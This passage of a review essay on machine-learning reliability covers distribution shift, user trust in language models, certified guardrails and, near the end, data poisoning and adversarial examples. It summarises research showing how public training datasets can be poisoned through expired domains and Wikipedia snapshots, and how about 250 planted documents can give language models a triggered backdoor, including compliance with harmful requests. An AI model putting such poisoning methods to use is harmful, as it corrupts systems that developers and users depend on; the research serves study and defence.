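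Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack may cost far more than an ordinary mistake, as when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. Suppose robust training lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%. Their formulas then give these break-even points:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Robust model pays if an attack costs more than |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55.5 ordinary mistakes |
| 1% | 5.5 ordinary mistakes |
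| 10% | 0.5 ordinary mistakes |

A company therefore needs at least a rough estimate of p. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which would put an upper limit on how common attacks are. They also suggest protections that are cheaper than a robust model, such as requiring a credit card before anyone can send queries, or digitally signing each labelled record so that later changes can be detected. They generally recommend against robust models but make exceptions, including for antivirus software sold to home users, because an attacker can buy a copy and take it apart.

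The argument is a sound way to make the decision, but the interviews give little sign that practitioners make it this way. None of Mink and colleagues' participants monitored for attacks, so they had not measured p. The share can also rise quickly once an attack works and others copy it. Raff and colleagues themselves rated the threats partly by judgment. They put the probability of planted training data near zero for a typical company, while ten of the organisations in Kumar and colleagues' study named it as the attack that would hurt them most. Kumar and colleagues asked about harm, not probability, so both could be right.

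### Data quality and changing data

Most faults in data are not caused by attackers. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed practitioners in high-stakes fields and described "data cascades", in which neglected data work causes harm that builds up through later stages of a project. According to Mink and colleagues' summary, developers found checking and cleaning data tedious and unglamorous, and focused too much on building models. Sambasivan and colleagues blamed this partly on university courses that neglect data engineering.

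One respondent quoted by Grosse and colleagues described such a chain of events in a malware detection system. Because a filter was badly set up, one widespread malware family took up too much of the training data. The retrained model performed worse than the previous one, which affected the deployed system. The respondent thought it looked rather like a poisoning attack, but the cause was the filter. The team at least had an earlier model for comparison, which a hospital installing its first sepsis score would not have.

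Mink and colleagues' interviews suggest why such faults can spread so far. Data scientists often did not know how another team had collected or processed their data, and an engineer who collected data knew little about the models that others would build from it. One participant trained on whatever data the client supplied. Several considered data safe because it came from inside the organisation, without knowing whether anyone had protected it. In these examples, practitioners assumed that nobody had tampered with the data, largely without considering the question.

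Practitioners are more alert to changing data. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study occasionally compared current data with data from a month earlier. Shankar and colleagues (2022) interviewed engineers responsible for keeping models running and describe frequent retraining, with older versions kept in case a new one fails. People who work this way clearly do not expect the data to stay the same. But others in Mink and colleagues' study waited for clients to report errors, and several did not monitor their models at all.

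Grosse and colleagues asked survey respondents for their most pressing security challenges. Only ten of the concerns they raised were about ordinary machine learning problems such as changing data, compared with 35 about conventional computer security. Because the question was about security, respondents who worried about changing data had little reason to mention it, so the survey provides little evidence of how common that worry is.

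Testing before release may not cover the conditions in which people will use a model. One data scientist in Mink and colleagues' study invited the team to give a model any input they liked and offered a treat to anyone who broke it. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers or unusual formats. Such tests can catch a typing error that produces an absurd prediction, but they are unlikely to reveal that a model works worse for older patients, because each record looks normal.

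A hospital could find that out by testing the model on its own patients. In survey results that Nong and colleagues published in 2025, most US hospitals that used predictive models reported checking the models' accuracy on local data, but a substantial minority did not. Fewer hospitals reported checking for bias than for accuracy. A hospital that skipped the accuracy check may have trusted the vendor's figure or lacked the staff to do the work. A reported check could be anything from a quick count of alarms to a full external validation.

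### Trusting a model after seeing one answer

Large language models, which answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary words, leave the choice of task to the user. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people decide what to use them for. On a fixed test, a model's accuracy is

Σ p(x) t(x)

where p(x) is the share of the test made up of question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In use, accuracy is

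Σ h(x|f) t(x)

where h(x|f) is the share of question x among those that people choose to give to model f. People's expectations therefore help determine the distribution that the model meets.

A more capable model can then be less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly assume that the second can do all three. If there are 100 questions of each type, users give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. They give the second model all 300, and it answers 200 correctly, or 67%. The second model produces twice as many correct answers, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good.

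To measure people's expectations, Vafa and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, on subjects from law to logical reasoning.

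Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict which pairs would, and showed participants more of those. They collected 18,972 examples and used them to predict which questions people would give to various real models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but the trend reversed when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction. In that case, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose for them.

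This is direct evidence of misplaced trust, but it comes from an artificial situation. The participants were not deciding whether to hand over real work, and a prediction based on their estimates determined the choice of questions. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. A newer model that fails on fewer questions leaves less room for overconfidence, though its remaining failures may be harder to anticipate.

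*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment in which people with a financial incentive made economic choices, for example about risk or waiting for money, and predicted what an AI system would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the AI's. Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. The experiment concerned preferences rather than correct answers, but someone who assumes that a model decides as people do could easily delegate the wrong decisions to it.

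However, people do not always expect too much of algorithms. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used bids to measure trust in an AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors planted in either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. If people expect the tool to fail on the same tasks they find hard, errors on simple diagrams should surprise them more. But the average bid was $0.23 after errors on simple diagrams and $0.25 after errors on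 complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

The number of errors mattered, but less than it should have. Someone who cares only about the average payoff and expects the success rate to stay the same would bid that rate times $0.50.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Bid implied by the success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

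By this measure, participants trusted the tool too little at every error rate. But their bids fell by only $0.06 from the best tool to the worst, while the expected payoff fell by $0.20. Some of their caution may have been reasonable, because they had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and could not be sure of getting them right.

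## Experiments that change the data a model is tested on

Experiments that change the test data can show whether a model holds up on new data, while interviews can show only that people expect it to. Researchers train a model, count its errors on test data, then alter something about the data and count the errors again. Because the model stays the same, the altered data must account for any increase in errors that is too large to be chance.

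D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe three ways to do this, which they call stress tests:

- compare groups within an ordinary test set, such as patients with lighter and darker skin
- use a test set that differs from the original in a particular way, such as photographs from another type of camera
- edit single inputs and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't

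Comparing error rates across groups can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the average. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) cites an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs. The programs' error rates were below 1% for light-skinned men but reached 35% for dark-skinned women. The usual test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so programs could score well overall despite these errors.

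Researchers have the most control when they edit existing test inputs, because nothing else changes. A new test set is closer to real use, but it often differs from the old one in unintended ways, as it did in the best-known experiment of this kind.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers rank image classifiers by how often their top prediction matches the label on its 50,000 validation images, which cover 1,000 classes of object. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure. They searched the same website, Flickr, for photographs from a similar period and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object.

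Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. Four of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Original images | New images | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

On another common measure, which counts a model as right if the label is among its top five predictions, the best model's accuracy fell by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

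Chance can't explain losses this large, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Overfitting to a much-used test set doesn't seem to explain them either, although Seldin and Hand both warn about it and researchers had been tuning models on the original images for nearly ten years. With overfitting, later models should have gained little on the new images, but each extra point on the original images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise found no sign of this kind of overfitting on SQuAD, a popular reading comprehension test.

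This is good evidence against the warning for these tests. Recht and colleagues point out that reusing the test data might still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new images were harder.

### Why the new images were harder

Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that contained, say, a goldfish. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, and images with a high one are easier for models too. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using a different rule for each:

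| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take only images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the most frequently selected images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

They reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels. Even so, the choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks they tested.

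*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching behind the headline figure, although the matched set seems the fairest comparison. Only about ten workers saw each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy, and matching on them selected new images that were harder than their frequencies suggested.

Two groups of images can have the same measured selection frequency but very different contents, as an invented example shows. Suppose 90% of workers would select a clear image and 60% would select a murky one. The original set is 80% clear, because its makers had already thrown out many bad pictures, while the pool of new candidates is only 30% clear. If ten workers see each image, exactly eight will select it 19% of the time when it is clear and 12% of the time when it is murky. By Bayes' rule, 86% of the images with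 this result in the original set are clear, but only 41% of those in the new pool.

Engstrom and colleagues showed the images again, to 40 workers each. The average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the two sets had not matched. After correcting for the difference, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point loss remained unexplained. They also reran the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten, and the loss grew from 12 points to 14. This second test strongly supports their account because it directly varies the suspected cause.

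The losses in accuracy may also arise because many images have more than one valid label. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but ImageNet gives it one label, and a model that names a different object counts as wrong. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, report that about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the originals. When they accepted any valid label, 315 models lost between 0 and 11 points instead of between 6 and 14, and 78 of the models lost less than one point.

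That comparison is less reliable than it looks because the extra labels for the two sets came from separate projects, and a project that accepted labels more readily would make its set look easier. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each set found much closer shares, 34.4% and 30.0%. This correction also can't simply be added to Engstrom's, because the cluttered photographs may be the same ones that fewer workers select.

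Models did score lower on the new images, but the new images were also harder than the old ones. On images of equal difficulty, the drop seems closer to a few points than to 11 to 14. Even a careful team with the original instructions could not draw a second sample from the same distribution, as the i.i.d. assumption requires, so a hospital has little reason to expect its patients to match those in a vendor's data.

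### Models that tie on the test and differ elsewhere

A neural network starts from random values, and training adjusts them step by step. Training it again with a different random seed, the number that sets these random choices, gives a different model from the same data. D'Amour and colleagues used this to test whether a good score on held-out data settles how a model will behave elsewhere:

1. Fix the design of the network, the training data and all the settings.
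2. Train it many times, changing only the seed.
3. Confirm that the resulting models have nearly the same accuracy on held-out data.
4. Test them all on altered data, and see how far apart they are.

If the models perform equally well in step 3 but differently in step 4, the training procedure is underspecified. An important difference between the models depends on the random seed because the data and the test don't determine it.

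For the vision experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 of BiT, a larger model first trained on a far bigger collection of images. They then severely distorted the ImageNet test images. The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
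| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The scores of the 50 copies of ResNet-50 varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 points apart. A buyer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the best copy, because a copy's score on that test had no clear relation to its score on distorted images.

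In the medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values. They tested the versions on 3,712 ordinary images and on 287 from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The versions' AUROCs varied more on the new camera, and a difference in variation this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Two versions gave almost equally reliable risk estimates on each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. The evidence from a similar experiment on skin conditions was weaker. Only one of the four skin types analysed showed more variation than chance would easily produce, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

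D'Amour and colleagues name underspecification as a key reason why deployed models fail, but their vision results support a somewhat weaker claim. They tested 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds. Pixelating the images lowered the copies' accuracy by 56 points on average, while the seed moved a copy's accuracy only a few points either way, so most of the damage was common to all 50. The experiments do show that two models with the same test score are not necessarily interchangeable.

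### Cows, camels and shortcuts

Groh uses a well-known example to explain shortcut learning, in which a model learns something other than the intended rule. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model trained on them can do well by using the ground to tell the animals apart. Testing the model on a photograph of a cow on a beach reveals the shortcut.

Suppose half the photographs show cows and half show camels, and 5% of each have the other animal's usual background. Here are three rules that a model might learn, with invented accuracies:

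| Rule | Held-out photographs | Only photographs with the unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Background alone | 95% | 0% |
| Shape alone | 95% | 95% |
| Shape and background | 98% | 60% |

If a model can learn only one of the two simpler rules, the held-out test gives no basis for choosing between them. This is underspecification, and some seeds will produce a usable model. If the model can learn the combined rule, training will favour it every time, because it is the most accurate rule on data like the training data. The models from all seeds will then have the same weakness, so picking the best of 50 won't help.

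D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative because a doctor who drew one may have known things the photograph did not show. But they would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

### When accuracy on old and new data rises together

There is also substantial evidence against the pessimistic view that the experiments so far seem to favour. In work published in 2021, which forms part of Miller's thesis, Miller and colleagues tested more than 100,000 models on over 60 changes of data. Accuracy usually fell, but in most cases the models that were better on the old data were also better on the new data, and the relation was close to a straight line. This relation, which researchers call "accuracy on the line", held across different network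 designs, training methods and amounts of training data.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Give each classifier an ability s and each image a difficulty, and let the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty, in the form of a bell curve, then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(1 + σ²) )

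where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Take σ = 1, and let the average difficulty rise from 0 to 0.5. A classifier with ability 1 falls from 76% to 64%, and one with ability 2 falls from 92% to 86%. Everyone loses, the order stays the same, and the better classifier loses less. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this is the true explanation, and it leaves out shortcuts altogether, since an image is equally difficult for every classifier.

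A small experiment shows the same ordering. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks to classify aerial photographs from one collection and tested them on two others, using only the classes the collections shared.

| Network | Held-out images | AID collection | Held-out images | UCMerced collection |
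|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 88.2% | 98.2% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% | 91.0% | 98.4% | 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

The three networks rank in the same order in every column, but the gap between the best and the worst is 0.6 points on the held-out images in the UCMerced experiment and 7 points on UCMerced itself. A buyer who treated the three as equal because of their held-out scores could have chosen a network that scored 7 points lower on UCMerced than the best one.

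In 2024, Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset with as many classes as ImageNet but entirely different ones, and trained well-known network designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Because each network was trained on new data, the result is about designs rather than trained models. It suggests that years of competition on one dataset produced methods that are better in general, which is evidence against Hand's charge that much of the progress was an illusion.

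Stable rankings are compatible with D'Amour's results. Miller's models range from poor to excellent, and large differences in accuracy tend to persist when the data changes. D'Amour's copies differ by only a tenth of a point on the ordinary test, so their ranking there is almost no help in predicting their ranking on altered data. A practitioner can reasonably choose the clearly better model, but the vendor's accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well it will do on altered data.

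The relation can also reverse. In 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues argued that accuracy on the line appears so often partly because popular test collections rarely contain changes that make a model's shortcut misleading. In the cows and camels example, the combined rule beats the shape rule by 98% to 95% on held-out photographs, where 5% of the backgrounds are unusual. It still leads by 96% to 95% when 10% are unusual, but at 20% it falls to 92% and the shape rule is better. A test collection with few unusual backgrounds would therefore make the wrong model look better, and an average over the whole collection would hide the photographs on which that model fails.

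### Do special training methods help?

Designers have invented many training methods for domain generalisation. Typically, they train a model on data from several sources, such as a group of hospitals, using a method meant to keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. They then test the model on a source that was not in the training data.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods in 2020, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, giving each the same network and the same amount of tuning. None beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Hand had warned that inventors get better results from their own methods than from rival ones, and the earlier reports of success look like an example of this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also pointed out the practical difficulty of choosing a method's settings without seeing any data from the place where the model will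 run.

WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, tests models on changes in data that occur in practice. Its tasks include finding tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, and identifying animals in pictures from new wildlife cameras. Models trained in the ordinary way were much less accurate on the changed data, and the methods then available for handling such changes did not consistently do better.

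Larger models with more varied training data have done better on changed test data. BiT beats ResNet-50 by 10 points on unaltered images and by 36 on pixelated ones, but the two models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison can't separate the causes. Miller conjectures that a new algorithm alone is unlikely to remove the losses. Training a classifier to resist small malicious changes to its inputs didn't help in the one case that Recht and colleagues tried. That CIFAR-10 classifier lost as much accuracy on a rebuilt test set as its accuracy on the original one would predict.

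### A guarantee when the mix of requests changes

Another remedy is to let the model decline to answer. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer only when a confidence score is high enough. Each system comes with a certificate that, for example, at least 90% of the answers it gives are correct. Suppose a system answers 22 fresh test requests and gets them all right. An exact calculation shows that a system with a true error rate of 10% would do this less than 10% of the time, so the designer can certify the system with 90% confidence.

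The proof behind the certificate relies on the i.i.d. assumption. Priye and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption in tests of models that sort the requests people type to a digital assistant. About 6% of the requests in their evaluation data were out of scope, meaning that the assistant had no function for them. When they raised this share to 30%, only 75% of the old system's answers were correct (its precision), below the 90% minimum set by the certificate.

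A designer who knows the new share exactly can correct for it by reweighting the test requests. This correction brought precision back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the share was estimated, the system answered 68.7% of requests with 86.7% precision, still below the target.

Priye and colleagues also turned some of the models' confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. This is concept shift, so reweighting cannot help. When they did this to 5% of those answers, fresh labels restored the target, but the system could answer only about half the requests. At 10%, it could no longer certify anything, so it answered no requests.

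They then tested whether monitoring would catch the problem. It raised an alarm within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time when the change was 2.5%. Small changes are hard to detect because someone has to check many answers. By a rough calculation, if a system's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, someone has to check about 540 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in a single test. Until it is detected, users keep receiving the extra errors while the certificate still looks valid.

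The experimenters chose the 30% share of out-of-scope requests, but their data already contained a smaller mismatch. In the dataset's official test set, 18% of requests are out of scope, about three times the share in the evaluation data.

### Rewording questions for language models

Language models sit examinations that consist largely of multiple-choice questions, and designers quote the scores as evidence of medical or legal knowledge. Bedi and colleagues tested what such a score means in a study that appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. They took medical examination questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A clinician checked that the altered questions still made sense, which left 68. All six models lost accuracy:

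| Model | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 |

A model that had worked out the answer should be able to detect when it is missing from the options. Drops in accuracy this large suggest that several models were partly matching questions to familiar answers. However, some of the drop may come from the format, because rejecting every other option is a different task from recognising a good one, and doctors might do worse at it too.

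Results in mathematics are similar. In 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues presented GSM-Symbolic, a set of altered school arithmetic problems. Some contain an extra sentence that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. Every model they tested lost accuracy on those problems, by 65% in the worst case.

Most of these models date from 2024 and the rest from early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The two that lost least in the medical study, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the two that work through a problem at length before answering. Leading models now generally do this, so newer models may lose less. With 68 questions, however, the gap between those two models is only five answers, and neither experiment shows how a model from late 2026 would do. Finding out would require repeating the test, preferably with questions written after the model's training ended.

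### The experimenter chooses the change

These experiments can show that a model depends on something it shouldn't, or that one model withstands a particular change better than another. The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because it depends on the experimenter's choices. With the same models and the same pool of photographs, one rule for selecting images lowered accuracy by 12 points and another raised it by 2. Recht and colleagues say they could have built an even harder test set from correctly labelled images. D'Amour's vision experiment used distortions at the highest available strength.

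Experimenters can also make a harder test by keeping only the images that existing models get wrong, but this keeps mislabeled images along with difficult ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), models that scored 72% on the full rebuilt ImageNet set scored 23% on the images kept by one such filter, and 45% on the kept images that had verified labels.

The size of the drop varies even among natural changes. ResNet-18 lost 9 points on one collection of aerial photographs and 14 on the other, and Almansour and Tonguz note that switching collections changes several things at once. The model could lose 2 points or 30 on a third collection. Groh advises asking people who know the setting which differences are likely to matter, and building tests around those. A nurse might mention a new monitor, or a ward that takes the oldest patients. Such tests are more relevant than simulated snow, but they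 cover only the changes that somebody thought of, and they don't measure how often those changes will happen.

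## Experiments with hostile training data and hostile inputs

An attacker looks for whatever makes a particular model fail, whereas most of the experimenters who altered photographs or rebuilt test sets were not targeting any one model. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker. Suppose a filter misses 1% of malicious programs, and an attacker can disguise one program in 100 ways, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one disguise works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 disguises it is 95%. Disguises of the same program probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower these figures, but an attacker who learns from each failure could raise them.

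Under the i.i.d. assumption, a kind of input that almost never occurs can do almost no harm, however badly the model handles it, but an attacker can submit that input every time. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) write that designers have traditionally assumed a benign environment in both training and testing. They grant that this assumption helped designers invent effective algorithms, but the assumption ignores anyone who alters the data at either stage. Planting records in the data before training is called data poisoning. An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still be able to change the finished model's inputs.

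### The price of a share in a public dataset

Developers train large models on more text and images from the web than anyone can check. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) explains that this has seemed acceptable because neural networks tolerate a lot of random label error, and noisy data can even help them on unfamiliar inputs. But tolerating random errors doesn't mean a model will tolerate errors chosen by an attacker, even if the attacker can add only a few bad items among billions.

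Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could change the training data. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could do so in practice. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired, and anyone who buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because it had taken nearly a year to compile, and some domains had expired by then.

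To test whether people still download old datasets, the researchers bought several lapsed sites for each of ten datasets, logged the requests, and answered each with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Another attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture, worked more than 90% of the time.

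Language models learn partly from Wikipedia, usually from copies that the site releases at regular intervals. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but any edit present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits, without making any themselves, to estimate that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They call their method conservative, but they expect that limits on rapid editing and bans on offenders would keep a real attacker below these figures.

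Dataset maintainers can protect images by publishing a digital fingerprint of each one, so that downloaders can reject any file that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets did so after the researchers' warning. But a strict check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, almost all of which were probably harmless. Three more large datasets came out after the researchers first published their findings, and none had fingerprints. Their makers may have decided that they would lose too many images, or they may never have considered using fingerprints.

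### Why volume does not dilute a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, directly tested the belief that more clean training data dilutes poisoned data. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. The model wrote gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally.

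Researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens, or word fragments, for each parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. Counting repeats and variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models. The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size.

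If only the planted documents' share of the training text mattered, a model trained on more text would need proportionally more of them. The last column below shows how many each model would need, assuming the smallest needs 250.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed if the share mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
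| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The belief in dilution is therefore wrong by a factor of about 20 for the largest model. Dilution works for averages because every clean record moves the mean back towards the right value, which is why the proofs about contaminated averages could tie the damage to the share of bad data. A backdoor is a rule about what follows one rare phrase. Clean documents do not contain the phrase, so adding more of them gives the model almost no evidence against the rule. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset some dilution.

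Whatever the reason, a growing dataset helps the attacker, who has more places to plant documents and needs no more of them than before.

The pattern held for other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the data used for fine-tuning, the shorter training on selected examples that follows the main training. The trigger then made the model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the attack succeeded.

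The results have important limits. All these behaviours are simple, and a more complicated one might need more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. After training a model on web text, companies also train it extensively to be helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage survives this later training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. A large volume of clean text does not protect a model in the first stage, but it is still uncertain how much of the danger reaches a finished product.

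An ordinary test would not reveal such a backdoor, because the test questions do not contain the trigger. Planted falsehoods can escape notice even without a trigger. In a 2025 study, Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a language model's training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data raised harmful answers to hostile prompts by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The increase is modest, but a hospital comparing models by these scores would have had no reason to avoid the poisoned one.

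Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a structured collection of medical knowledge. In their test, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The second figure depends on how common harmful answers were in the test.

### Ten thousand changes too small to see

The changes in an adversarial input are often too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that such changes can defeat even a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of n measurements. Suppose an attacker may change each measurement by at most ε. Changing each by the full ε, always in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by

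ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

Suppose a logistic regression model classifies pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and its weights all have size 0.1. Digital pictures commonly store 256 levels of brightness, so one level is about 0.004. Moving every pixel by one level in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.004 × 0.1 × 10,000, or 4. A score of 2, which means a probability of 88%, would fall to −2, or 12%.

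If the direction of each pixel's change is random, the changes mostly cancel. The typical effect is then 0.004 × 0.1 × √10,000, or 0.04, which leaves the probability at about 88%. The deliberate change has 100 times the effect, although every pixel moves by the same amount in both cases. A designer who tests a model with random noise will therefore learn almost nothing about how it withstands an attacker, and the gap widens as the number of pixels increases.

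Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten 3s and 7s to fool a model that tells them apart, which raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed each pixel to change by a quarter of the full range, which is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered to fool it, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training on digits with random noise gave almost no protection. Two networks trained with different kinds of noise still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the images altered to fool them.

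The calculation is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because designers keep them close to linear to make training easier. That part of the argument has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks respond along the line from an ordinary image to its altered version, and found the response less linear there than in random directions. The linear model still shows well how small changes can add up, but deep networks must have other weaknesses too.

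### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data, and keeps producing new ones as the model changes. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, it cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also cut the larger network's error rate on ordinary digits from 1.14% to 0.78%. But the test used the same quick attack method as the training, and a more thorough attack could cause more errors.

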